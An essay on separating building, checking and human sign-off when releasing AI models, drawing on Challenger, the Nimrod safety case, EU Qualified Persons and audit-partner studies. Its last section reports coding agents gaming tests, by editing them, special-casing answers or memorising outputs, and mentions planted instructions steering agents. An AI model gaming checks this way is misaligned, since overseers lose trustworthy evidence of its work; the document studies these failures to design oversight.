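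With so few misses, the second checker's true miss rate on those replies could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%, so the company would need a larger collection to compare candidates for the job. That collection would also need to include replies that people find hard to judge, because both checkers would do well on obvious cases and the company would learn little about where they fail together.

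## What does a named human signatory add?

Suppose the builder in the running example measured 6%, the witness measured 12%, and another week of investigation has not explained the gap. Someone still has to release the model, refuse it or pay for more tests. Under separation of duties that person is the signatory, whose signature can serve five purposes:

- It fixes who may refuse. If the pipeline's gate stays shut without one person's approval, that person can stop the release by doing nothing.
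- It gives someone a reason to read the evidence before the release instead of after an accident.
- It attaches liability, so that an employer, regulator or court knows whom to question and whom to punish.
- It records what was known. If the signatory signed a page showing both the 6% and the 12%, nobody can later say that the higher figure never reached the top.
- It accepts the residual risk, which test results alone cannot do.

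A named signatory can add liability, a record of the decision and the right to refuse a release, but a company can get some of these without the others. A signature on a one-line form makes the signer liable but records almost nothing, and a launch meeting that everyone attends may give nobody the right to refuse.

Liability is the clearest reason for wanting a human signatory. Dykstra (2026) argues in *Accountable partial understanding* that a colleague who signs off on a change can testify about it and face sanctions for it, but an AI agent's approval makes nobody responsible unless the organisation has decided who answers for the agent. Dykstra also recommends keeping a register of what nobody yet understands about a system. A signatory could sign this register along with the test results to show which risks they had knowingly accepted.

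### When a refusal counts

On the night of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the Space Shuttle's booster rockets, argued against launching *Challenger* the next morning because they feared the cold would stiffen the rubber seals in the boosters. NASA managers objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the approval, so a vice-president in Utah signed and faxed it. *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

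McDonald was competent and willing to refuse, but his refusal had no effect because someone else could sign instead. The authority to refuse therefore has to include a rule about what happens after a refusal. If a superior can override the signatory, the superior should have to sign personally, with the written refusal attached.

A signatory also needs to hear dissent. Nobody had told the NASA officials who made the final decision that Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch. In the running example, the witness should report directly to the signatory, because a summary by the builder's manager might describe the 12% as "some variation between test runs".

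The signatory also needs protection from retaliation, as does anyone who brings bad news. Thiokol sidelined McDonald after he told the presidential commission about the argument, then reversed the decision under pressure from Congress. In 2018, British regulators fined the chief executive of Barclays £642,430 for trying to find out who had written an anonymous letter raising concerns about a senior recruit.

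The signatory also needs time and competence, more ordinary conditions that companies can easily neglect. At two minutes a page, a 300-page safety case takes ten hours to read, so a signatory who receives it the evening before a launch will read only the summary. If the witness's figure is twice the builder's, the signatory should know enough to ask why and to recognise a bad answer, but does not have to be able to run the tests.

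A company should also name the signatory before testing starts. In their 1999 review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability makes people think more carefully mainly when they know about it before forming an opinion, and when they must justify themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they do not know. People who learn of it afterwards tend to defend what they have already decided. It is harder to keep the audience's views unknown, since everyone in an AI company usually knows that the chief executive wants to launch.

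Even a signatory with enough time may defer to a computer's recommendation. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flying task, some of them with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. In a follow-up experiment, students made fewer such errors if they were accountable for their accuracy or their overall performance. This gives some support to personal accountability, though students in a simulator had much less to lose than an executive does. The results also suggest that a signatory should see the evidence before seeing whether a dashboard recommends release.

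### Four working models

Other fields have attached personal names to decisions for decades, in quite different ways.

| Signer | What the person signs | What the person must check | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified Person (EU medicines) | A register entry for each batch, certifying that the manufacturer made and checked it as the law and the product's licence require | Three formal points personally; the signer may delegate the other checks but remains responsible for them | Suspension, or loss of the right to certify |
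| Licensed engineer (US) | Drawings, calculations and reports, marked with a personal seal | That the engineer did the work or directly supervised it | Fines, loss of licence, negligence claims |
| Chief executive and finance chief (US Sarbanes-Oxley Act) | Each quarterly and annual report | That they have read it, know of nothing misleading in it and have evaluated the company's controls | For a false certificate, up to 10 years in prison and $1 million if knowing, 20 years and $5 million if wilful |
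| Senior manager (UK finance) | A statement of the areas he or she is responsible for | That he or she takes reasonable steps to prevent breaches there | Fine or ban; up to seven years in prison for a reckless decision that causes a bank to fail |

The closest match to an AI release signatory is the Qualified Person in EU medicines manufacturing. The EU's medicines directive (2019 text, EUR-Lex) requires every manufacturer to have at least one permanently available. Qualified Persons usually need a four-year university course in a subject such as pharmacy or chemistry, plus two years' experience of testing medicines at a licensed manufacturer. The register of batches they certify must stay open to inspectors for at least five years.

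The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015) requires the Qualified Person who certifies a batch to ensure personally that the manufacturing licence permits the certification, that the company has met any extra national requirements, and that the register records the decision. The annex lists 21 further points that the Qualified Person may delegate to trained staff or outside firms, including factory audits and checks that test results meet the specification. The batch must stay at the factory or in quarantine at another approved site until a Qualified Person certifies it.

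With so much delegated, the final signature could become a formality. The annex says that Qualified Persons will have to rely on the company's quality system, but should have continuing assurance that this reliance is well founded. Britain kept the role after leaving the EU. The Royal Society of Biology's *QP Code of Practice* (2025) warns that certifying without adequate oversight may be professional misconduct, and that certifying a batch without making sure the checks took place is misconduct, even if the failure was unintentional.

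The MHRA, the British medicines regulator, lets Qualified Persons certify from home because the final certification is only a small part of their duties (*Maintaining control remote working and QP certification*, 2020). This seems right. Someone who knows the factory well and has followed its problems for months may have good reason to sign in five minutes, while someone who has never visited may learn little from an afternoon with the file. The same applies to someone who signs for an AI release but first hears of the candidate at the launch meeting.

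The Royal Society of Biology's code also sets several conditions that help make a real refusal possible. Qualified Persons must decline to certify types of product they do not know well enough. Those who work under contract must make sure the company gives them free access to relevant people and documents. A Qualified Person under undue pressure can get confidential advice from a professional body, which can also strike members off its register. A manager who wants a doubtful batch released is therefore asking the Qualified Person to risk a career, which makes refusing easier. One gap in the system is that the EUR-Lex text lets the holder of the manufacturing licence act as the Qualified Person if qualified, so the owner of a small company can legally be both builder and signatory.

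Qualified Persons also answer a narrower question than an AI signatory would. A regulator has already decided that the medicine's benefits justify its risks, and the Qualified Person certifies that this batch matches what the regulator approved. If something unexpected happens during manufacturing, the Qualified Person can consider certifying the batch only if it still meets the registered specifications and an assessment finds that the effect is negligible. The signatory for an AI model may have only the company's own 10% limit to go by, and may have to judge whether that limit is sensible.

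An engineer's seal places more weight on personal knowledge of the work. In 1981 two walkways in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City collapsed and killed 114 people. The original design hung both walkways from the same long rods. During construction, these were replaced with two sets of shorter rods, so that the lower walkway hung from the upper one and the load on the upper walkway's connections doubled. The engineers approved the fabricator's drawings without calculating whether the connections could bear it. They argued that designing connections was customarily the fabricator's job, but Missouri revoked the licences of both the project engineer and the engineer whose seal was on the structural drawings.

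The seal's owner had relied on a colleague, who had relied on a supplier, and this seemed reasonable to everyone involved. The case is a good argument for requiring the signatory to ask who checked each critical claim. But the rule that engineers may seal only work they did or supervised would suit release approval poorly, because it makes the builder the signatory. Software also has no established seal. The US licensing exam for software engineers ended in 2019, after attracting only 81 candidates in six years.

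The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, has the harshest penalties of the four. But it is hard to prove what the signer knew. Richard Scrushy, the founder of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial under the Act's certification rules. A jury acquitted him in 2005, although several of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud at the company.

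An executive who certifies that a report is accurate "to my knowledge" has some incentive to know less. The Act addresses this by requiring the same executives to certify that they have set up and evaluated controls that bring important information to them. An AI company could similarly have its signatory certify that he or she knows of no evidence against the 10% claim and that the witness was free to send such evidence.

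The UK's Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016, makes senior managers responsible for areas of work instead of documents. When something goes wrong, a regulator can look up whose area it was and ask whether that person took reasonable steps. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove they had taken those steps, but changed the law so that the regulator has to prove they had not.

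One of the regime's cases was about a software release. In April 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers' accounts to a new computer platform run by a sister company, and many customers lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the regulator fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620, partly because he had not made sure that the bank had enough assurance of the supplier's readiness. He had relied too heavily on the word of the supplier, which was the builder in this case. The bank itself had to pay £48.65 million.

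### Blame without control

Liability does little good if it falls on the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, argues that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over it. The title compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it.

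One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which early accounts largely blamed on the operators. A valve had stuck open and was letting cooling water escape. The light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close, but the operators took it to mean the valve was closed. A signatory who sees "evaluation complete" on a dashboard could make a similar mistake if the label means only that the test program finished running.

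A release signatory usually has more control than an operator in an emergency, because the signatory has days rather than seconds to decide and can choose to do nothing. The crumple zone objection is strong, however, where the signatory isn't in a position to refuse. A middle manager whom the company tells to sign by Friday, without access to the witness, would take the blame for a decision they had little control over. A larger penalty would not help, because the manager could do nothing differently except resign.

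Two rules would reduce the danger. The company should stay liable alongside the signatory, as TSB did, and whoever judges the signatory should ask whether the decision was reasonable given the evidence at the time. A small risk that a signatory knowingly accepts for good reasons will sometimes lead to harm. Punishing every bad outcome would teach signatories to refuse everything or to avoid learning about risks.

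### Do signatures improve the work?

The best evidence on whether a personal signature changes anyone's work comes from company audits. The audit firm partner who led the check of a client's accounts traditionally signed the report in the firm's name. Several countries have since required the partner's own name.

Britain required audit partners to sign audit reports personally for financial years ending in April 2009 or later. *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) compared audits before and after the change, and compared British companies with matched companies in the United States and other European countries. After the change, audit fees rose, and auditors qualified their opinions more often, meaning that they recorded reservations about the accounts. Fewer companies reported profits that just met a target. Abnormal accruals, which are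 non-cash profits or losses beyond what similar companies usually book, also fell. Large abnormal accruals can be a sign that managers are manipulating the results.

The United States chose a weaker rule. For reports issued from 31 January 2017, audit firms had to name the partner in a separate form on the regulator's website within 35 days of the report first appearing in an official filing. The partner still signed only the firm's name. *What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li and colleagues, 2019) studied the rule's first year. Chan Li also co-wrote the British study. The main samples ranged from 2,203 to 3,226 companies, depending on the measure.

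A simple comparison of the years before and after the rule showed lower abnormal accruals and higher fees. *Audit partner identification and characteristics* (Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2019) also found better audits and higher fees in the first year. But something else in 2017 could have caused these changes, so Cunningham and colleagues looked for companies that the rule should not have affected. One group had already named their audit partner at shareholder meetings, and another had received their audit reports just before the rule began.

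Compared with these groups, eight of nine measures of audit quality showed no statistically significant change. The exception was that companies recognised bad news in their profits sooner. This result is weak evidence on its own, because even if naming partners had no effect, at least one of nine independent measures would pass a 10% significance test about 61% of the time. Fees rose by about 4% compared with companies that had already named their partners, but did not rise significantly compared with the other group.

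In Britain, the signature rule lowered the measure of abnormal accruals by 0.041 relative to the comparison companies. In the American comparison with early namers, the change was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.019 to a rise of 0.014. An effect as large as the British one is therefore unlikely in the United States, though a smaller one is possible.

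Cunningham and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. A name in a separate form may not have the psychological effect of signing the report itself. American partners also faced more lawsuits and closer supervision already, so one more source of pressure may have added little. The first reason cannot be the whole explanation, because Blay, Notbohm and colleagues (2014), in *Audit quality effects of an individual audit engagement partner signature mandate*, found no substantial change in quality after Dutch partners were required to sign the report itself.

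Later work has made the British result less certain. Liu (2017), in *Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts' Information Environment*, found that more financial analysts followed British companies after the rule, relative to companies in France, Germany and the Netherlands. But *The facade of accountability* (2025) compared British companies with those in four European markets that had adopted signatures earlier and found that abnormal accruals rose, which contradicts Carcello and Li on one of their main measures. The British rule also took effect during a financial crisis that hit countries differently, so the results could depend heavily on which countries are used for comparison.

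Naming people might sometimes do harm. *Audit Partner Identification*, by Deng, Kim and Ye, uses a theoretical model to show how audit partners who want to advance their careers may cut their fees aggressively once their names are public. The paper offers such side effects as one reason for the mixed findings on naming partners.

These studies do not establish that adding a name will make checks better. They also test only part of what a signature can do, because the rules changed only how visible the partners were. The partners could already refuse to approve a company's accounts, and they already answered to their firms and regulators. An AI company that gave someone a clear right to refuse a release for the first time would be making a bigger change. The effect could be larger, but nobody has run the equivalent study.

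A named signatory is at least easier to sanction. In 2020 the UK's audit regulator severely reprimanded the partner who led the 2014 audit of Conviviality, a drinks company, and permanently banned him from signing audit reports (FRC's *Final Decision Notice* (2020)).

### One signatory or a committee?

A committee can bring together people who understand security, biology and law, while a single signatory is unlikely to understand all three. A committee is also harder to bribe or bully. But each member can assume that someone else has read the difficult part, and afterwards each can say that the decision was the group's.

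How much this matters depends on the voting rule. Suppose the file on a release candidate contains evidence of a serious flaw, and a lone signatory who reads it carefully has a 60% chance of noticing. Five committee members read less carefully, and each notices with probability *p*, independently of the others. If any one of them can block the release, the committee does as well as the signatory when

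1 − (1 − *p*)⁵ = 0.6,

which gives *p* ≈ 0.17. The members can be much less careful than the signatory and still do as well together. If blocking takes three votes out of five and nobody changes anyone's mind, each member needs a 55% chance of noticing, so almost all of the advantage disappears.

Discussion can raise or lower the numbers. One member who notices the flaw can show it to the others, but a chair who opens by praising the model may discourage anyone from mentioning it. The members may also share a blind spot, in which case they do not notice flaws independently and *p* has to be higher.

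One person seems better suited than a committee to accept residual risk. A three-to-two vote shows that the members disagreed about whether one harmful request in ten is tolerable, but nobody has to explain why the committee accepted the risk. Some AI companies' safety policies already name the executives who decide. A committee can still find problems, which it is good at, if each member can file a written objection that the signatory must answer in writing before signing.

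## How are the checks and the signature combined into one decision?

Before a launch, a signatory may have the builder's results, a witness's report and several written objections. Safety-critical industries use a safety case to reach a single yes-or-no decision from such material. The developer argues that the system is acceptably safe, an independent assessor tries to refute the argument, and a responsible person accepts or refuses the remaining risk.

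In the running example, the developer argues that the candidate stays within the 10% limit because it complied with only 12 of 200 harmful requests. The assessor can challenge the claim with evidence that it is false, such as the witness's count of 24 out of 200. It can challenge the developer's evidence, for example by finding that the scoring program counted crashed runs as refusals. Or it can accept the count of 12 but dispute that it supports the claim, because 200 single-message requests show little about how the candidate responds when users spread a request over ten messages. Safety engineers call each of these doubts a defeater. The developer has to answer each one with new evidence, narrow the claim, or leave the doubt on the record for the signatory.

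Companies often put too little effort into challenging their safety cases. In his speech *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017), the British judge who led the inquiry described below, repeats a warning from the safety researcher Tim Kelly. Kelly warned that a safety case needs someone with the skill to write it and someone with the skill to challenge it, and that too often nobody has the second skill. A former railway inspector had told an earlier inquiry that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate.

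AI developers are still working out how to combine the checks and the signature into one decision. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that emerging safety practices for the most capable general-purpose models often conflict with established risk management and may undermine it. In the established process, an organisation decides how much risk it will accept before it analyses the risk, so a company that measures a risk of 6% and then sets its limit at 10% has reversed the order.

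### More independence for higher stakes

IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, requires the assessor to be more independent when more depends on the system. A system's safety integrity level, from 1 to 4, reflects how rarely it may fail when needed.

| Level | Failures allowed when the system is needed | Who may assess it, at minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 | An independent person |
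| 2 | Between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 | An independent person or department |
| 3 | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 | An independent department or organisation |
| 4 | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 | An independent organisation |

Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* explains that where the table gives two options, the choice depends on the company and the project. The more independent option suits a design that is new, complex or unlike anything the company has built. A frontier AI model is usually all of these, so a developer that borrowed the table should take the more independent option.

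A note in the standard, which Omron quotes, allows a company's own specialists to count as an "independent organisation" if their management and other resources are separate from those of the developers. Under the same note, a company without such specialists may have to hire outsiders even where the table requires only an independent person. If an AI company uses this note to present its internal safety team as an independent organisation, the signatory should ask who sets that team's budget.

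### Two legs, both sound

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) asks for two kinds of evidence about software that protects a reactor, because testing alone rarely shows that complex software is reliable enough. Its guide for inspectors, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), calls these two kinds of evidence production excellence and independent confidence building.

In the builder's leg, called production excellence, the supplier has to show that it followed accepted standards, managed quality and tested every function, and that people who did not specify or design the system did the main tests. In the other leg, a team independent of the supplier examines the finished software, how the supplier made it and the supplier's tests. The team should use different methods from the supplier's wherever reasonably practicable. For the most important systems, people independent of the checkers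 also judge whether the checks were adequate.

A stronger case for either the production process or the outside test can reduce what ONR expects of the other, but both must be sound, and neither is enough on its own. A company also can't count the same work twice, so if it uses an analysis to make up for a weakness in production, the independent team has to do something suitably different.

ONR's rule for failed checks is the most useful part for AI. If the independent team finds a significant number of faults, the company must correct them, go back through its production process to look for similar errors, and then repeat enough of the independent checks to show that the corrected system works. An AI developer that only trains its model to refuse the witness's 24 successful requests has corrected the known faults without looking for similar ones or showing that the corrected model works.

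ONR applies the two-leg procedure to any software that a company claims will fail fewer than about three times in ten when needed. The 10% claim would fall well within that range, although helping with a harmful request is rarely as serious as failing to shut down a reactor.

### Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, was flying over Helmand in Afghanistan. The crew got a fire warning within 90 seconds of refuelling in mid-air. They followed their emergency drills and turned for Kandahar, but the fire was in a part of the fuselage that they couldn't reach and that had no fire suppression. The aircraft exploded six minutes after the first warning, killing all 14 people on board.

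Fuel had most probably overflowed during refuelling and touched a duct carrying very hot air. Three design changes had created the danger: the original duct in about 1969, an addition to it in about 1979 and a permanent refuelling system in about 1989. In 2002 the Ministry of Defence began requiring safety cases for military aircraft, partly to find such hazards before they caused an accident. The Nimrod's safety case took nearly four years, from April 2001 to March 2005, and cost more than £400,000, according to the official inquiry, as quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

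Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, led that inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and criticised all three parties to it in the executive summary, which is reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*.

BAE Systems, the successor to the companies that had designed and modified the aircraft, did the first two phases. It left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". Hazard H73, the fire risk from the duct, was both. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards were still open.

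QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. It never clarified what that role involved, and it sent someone inadequately briefed to the critical handover meeting. It then signed off BAE's work without reading any of BAE's reports. The Independent reported that Haddon-Cave said QinetiQ had failed to act as the ministry's independent "conscience".

The ministry's project team for the Nimrod was the customer and accepted the work. It had given the task to a relatively junior person without adequate supervision, and it failed to read BAE's reports carefully. The team then dealt with the open hazards itself and classified H73 as "tolerable". Haddon-Cave later described the completed safety case being signed off during a PowerPoint session. Hardly anyone who flew or maintained Nimrods at their base knew that it existed.

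The duties were formally separate. One company wrote the Nimrod safety case, another advised on it independently, and officials had the authority to refuse it. But nearly everyone involved assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. A rule that no case can close while a hazard is open would have stopped the handover, but it would probably not have been enough by itself, because the project team could still have closed hazard H73 by calling it tolerable.

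*The Nimrod Review* concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident. This conclusion doesn't rely heavily on hindsight, since BAE had already listed hazard H73, and a similar duct had ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, while the safety case was still in progress.

The individuals were working under pressure. The ministry's logistics organisation aimed to cut its costs by 20% in five years, according to The Nimrod Review's *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*. Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, adds that so many committees dealt with safety that it was hard to tell who was responsible for what.

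### What changed after Nimrod

The ministry set up an independent regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, in April 2010. It also made named officers, called duty holders, personally accountable for risks to life. The MAA External Audit Panel's 2012 review, *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations*, found duty holders in place at three levels, each with a letter setting out their authority. Someone who delegates authority in such a letter stays responsible. The engineers responsible for an aircraft's safety can also go to the regulator without asking their commanders.

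The Military Aviation Authority's current rule, *RA 1020*, requires duty holders to make sure that the risk to life is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. Severe risks go to more senior people. Under a 2024 draft rule from the same authority, only the head of a service or someone more senior may hold a risk that could cause wide public concern, and the defence secretary should be told before the head of the service accepts it.

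The ministry did not accept all of Haddon-Cave's recommendations. He wanted the regulator to own each safety case, but the ministry gave ownership to the duty holders, with independent assurance and audits by the regulator. This seems better, because a regulator that owned the case would be auditing its own work. The ministry also kept the name "safety case". Haddon-Cave had wanted "risk case" because he thought people who set out to show that an aircraft is safe usually succeed.

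It is hard to tell how well the reform has worked. The 2012 review mostly checked whether the new posts and rules existed, and noted that the regulator had never been fully staffed. An undated tender document on Contracts Finder, the government's procurement website, says that the term "safety case" was still used inconsistently and that equipment teams still led much of the work.

### The file on the 10% claim

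The Nimrod officials had plenty of documents, but a signatory needs a file short enough to read, with the bad news as easy to find as the good. The file for the running example could fit on two pages.

| Part of the file | Contents |
|---|---|
| Claim | The candidate, identified by its hash, complies with at most 10% of a fixed class of harmful requests |
| Builder's result | 12 of 200 (6%) |
| Witness's result | 24 of 200 (12%) |
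| Rule fixed in advance | The gap must be no larger than chance would explain, and the witness may find at most 12 |
| Investigation | The scoring, the settings and the model version are not the cause, so the requests themselves must differ, unless the gap is luck |
| Not tested | Long tasks in which the model uses tools; whether the model recognises a test |
| Dissent | A builder's engineer thinks the witness's requests are unrealistically elaborate. One of the witness's testers thinks real attackers would try harder |
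| Options | Refuse; run one larger test; change the model and start again |

The signatory cannot choose "approve", because the candidate has failed both parts of the rule. The dissenters write their own entries, and the witness sends its part directly to the signatory. BAE could keep quiet about its open hazards partly because nobody else had gone through its reports to count those hazards.

In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) recommend something similar for AI in sensitive fields such as health care and credit. They want evaluators to report disagreements instead of averaging them away, and to preserve named minority reports when they cannot agree. They argue for this but do not test it.

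### Must every check pass?

Suppose three checks address the same claim. Each one wrongly passes 10% of bad candidates and wrongly fails 10% of good ones, and their errors are independent. If all three must pass, a bad candidate gets through with probability 0.1³, or 0.1%, but a good one is refused with probability 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If two passes out of three are enough, both kinds of error have the probability

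3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

| Rule | Bad candidates approved | Good candidates refused |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 10% | 10% |
| All three must pass | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Two of three must pass | 2.8% | 2.8% |

The choice depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose that 20 of every 100 candidates are bad. Compared with the majority rule, requiring all three checks to pass prevents about 0.54 bad releases and causes about 19.4 extra refusals of good candidates. The stricter rule is worth using if a bad release is more than 36 times as harmful as a wrongful refusal. That condition seems easy to meet for a model that might help someone make a weapon, since a wrongful refusal usually delays release by only a few weeks. A majority is enough when the possible harm is minor, such as a bad restaurant recommendation.

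The case for the strict rule is weaker when the checks tend to miss the same bad candidates. If 4% of bad candidates get past all three checks at once, and each check still misses 10% overall, the strict rule approves 4.0% of bad candidates and the majority rule 5.1%. The strict rule still refuses 27% of good candidates if those errors stay independent, so a bad release would now have to do about 92 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal to justify the strict rule. A company would then do better to replace one of the checks with a different kind than to argue about the voting rule.

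A majority rule makes sense only for checks of the same claim. Passes on cybersecurity and privacy can't offset a failure on biological weapons. Konrad and colleagues similarly score a proposed use of AI on six requirements, including independent checking, monitoring and a named accountable party, and a zero on any required one blocks the use. If the use passes all six, the responsible institution may consider approving it but doesn't have to.

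The scores record whether each requirement is present and properly documented. On paper, the Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser and an accountable project team. An assessor who looked only at the documents might have given it full marks for both, so someone also has to check that the adviser read the reports.

### When the results still disagree

The rules for disagreement work best if the company writes them down before it has a result to defend. One reasonable set for the 10% claim is:

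1. The builder and the witness get a fixed time, perhaps a week, to find the cause.
2. If they find it, the witness repeats the test on fresh requests with the cause removed.
3. If they do not, the signatory relies on the less favourable result.
4. The signatory may order one larger test, with the pass mark set in advance, and must accept its outcome.

The limit of one extra test is important because a bad candidate is more likely to pass if the builder can keep asking for tests. If each test wrongly passes a bad candidate 5% of the time, five tests will produce at least one pass about 23% of the time.

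In the example, the week has passed and nobody has explained the gap, so the signatory orders the larger test. The witness writes 500 new requests. The test allows at most 38 compliant answers, the highest number that would support the 10% claim with 95% confidence. The witness finds 47, which is too many to pass.

The signatory refuses the release because 47 out of 500 is weak evidence that the candidate meets the 10% limit. The observed rate is 9.4%, which is under the limit, but if the true rate were exactly 10%, a result of 47 or lower would still come up about 36% of the time.

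In the larger sample, the witness had spread 100 of the 500 requests over several messages. The model complied with 31 of those (31%) and with 16 of the other 400 (4%). The builder had measured its own 200 requests correctly, but they were all single messages, so the witness's mixture was harder. The 9.4% therefore depends on the witness's decision to spread a fifth of its requests over several messages. If it had spread half of them, the expected rate would have been 17.5%.

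### Overrides and urgent fixes

A signatory can accept a known risk, but nobody should be able to change a failed check to a pass. If the company releases the candidate anyway, it should record the result as "failed, and released for these reasons". The person who gives the reasons should be more senior than the signatory and outside the builder's chain of command. The military's rule that graver risks go to more senior people is a good model. Such an override should expire, perhaps after 30 days, so that exceptions do not become normal. For the gravest risks, a company could decide in advance that nobody may override a failed check.

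Urgent fixes make the rules harder to keep to. Haddon-Cave proposed letting the commands that operated aircraft decide alone whether to issue emergency clearances to fly outside the normal limits. The ministry refused because this would have reduced safety assurance. It left these clearances with senior officers who did not manage daily flying, and had the new regulator monitor them.

An AI company has an easier option than an air force in the middle of a war because it can usually withdraw its product. Suppose that three weeks after a release, someone publishes a prompt that gets around the safeguards. One engineer on duty should be able to switch off the affected feature or return to the last approved version immediately, without asking anyone. These actions mostly reduce risk, although customers who depend on the feature may suffer. A new filter needs approval because it could block legitimate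 medical questions or open another gap. The witness could test the affected claim the same day, and the signatory could approve the filter for a week while the remaining checks continue. The approval lapses if those checks aren't finished by then.

### Approval after a change

Every change creates a new release candidate, but restarting the approval from scratch each time would make small repairs so expensive that companies would put them off. Civil aviation regulators review the safety case for the change, and the Civil Aviation Authority's *Assessment of Change Safety Cases* (2019) sets out a method for this.

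A shorter version for AI would list, beside each claim, the parts of the candidate that the claim depends on. Changing a part reopens every claim that depends on it. A new filter reopens the claims about harmful requests, but probably not the one about who can copy the weights. Retraining the model reopens nearly every claim about its behaviour. The witness should check the list, because a builder in a hurry will tend to underestimate how much its change affects.

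Small changes can also add up to a hazard, as three modifications to the Nimrod did over about 20 years. A company should repeat the whole assessment after a set number of changes or a set time, whichever comes first. It should also reassess a claim when new evidence bears on it, even if the model hasn't changed.

In the running example, the builder retrains the model to keep track of a request across several messages. Following ONR's rule, it also looks for other tests that assumed single messages, and finds that its test for dangerous medical advice did too. The new candidate has a new hash and a stricter claim, that it complies with at most 10% of single-message requests and at most 10% of longer ones. The witness writes 500 fresh requests of each kind, with a pass mark of 38 for each, and counts 17 compliant answers to the single messages and 33 to the longer ones. The builder counted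 15 and 29 on its own 500 of each, and chance could explain the differences.

The signatory approves the candidate for conversation only, for six months. The gate keeps the model's tools for long tasks switched off because nobody has tested them. In a statement above the signature, the signatory accepts that the model may help with about one in fifteen of the longer harmful requests and that it may have recognised some of the tests.

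## Do the rules hold when the builder and the checker are AI agents?

A coding agent, an AI system that can edit files and run programs, can write software and its tests and report success before anyone has read the code. Some agents also change themselves by rewriting the instructions, tools or memory they will use on the next task. In both cases, the builder produces the release candidate and the evidence for it in the same session.

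The case against self-certification applies to agents as it does to people, but some problems are worse with agents. Agents write more than people can read, so the only reviewer with enough time may be another agent, perhaps a copy of the builder. Dykstra adds that outsiders can steer an agent by planting instructions in a document it reads. Agents also sound about equally confident whether or not they have good grounds, so a reviewer doesn't get the warning that a human colleague's hesitation would give.

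### How agents treat tests they can see

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in existing collections of programming tasks so that the tests contradicted the written instructions. They told the agents to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so an agent could pass only by cheating. With one altered test per task, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks in large projects but only 2.9% of short, self-contained ones. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised the test and returned the answer needed to pass, or returned an object programmed to equal anything it was compared with.

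Hiding the tests cut successful cheating almost to zero, but the agents then did worse on ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided that drop in performance and stopped agents from editing the tests, but didn't stop them from cheating in other ways. Letting the agent stop and flag the task for a human reduced GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9% on tasks whose tests contradicted each other, but had much less effect on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

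Those models are more than a year old, and the tasks could not be completed honestly. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) examined 504 steps of ordinary work by four coding agents. No agent marked a test to be skipped, and no agent's code passed its tests while failing the original ones, although a few agents claimed to have finished when no hidden test passed. Tampering still occurs, though. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists recent cases, including an agent that acknowledged a rule against modifying tests and then added a file to the test folder anyway. Agents probably tamper more when they can't pass honestly, which is also when a signatory most needs to know that they failed.

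An agent can also get a faulty program past weak tests without changing the tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), the study of large programs that Sion and April cite, set agents 30 tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. One agent produced a 2,900-line table of memorised answers instead of a working compiler. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had pass rates 43 to 48 percentage points lower on hidden tests that combined several features than on the visible tests. Across all the agents, the worst gaps grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program size.

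Zhao and colleagues seem to go too far in calling the whole gap reward hacking, meaning that the agent scored well without doing what the score was supposed to measure. An agent that honestly tried to make the features work together and failed would leave the same gap, and weaker models did have larger gaps. The signatory would see the same passing tests either way.

### Sion and April's design

Sion and April propose keeping the checking out of the builder's reach. Their framework rests on five principles:

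1. **No self-certification.** The builder's tests never count as evidence on their own.
2. **Information asymmetry.** The builder never sees the verifier's tests. It receives only examples of failures that it can reproduce, so it cannot tune the program to the tests.
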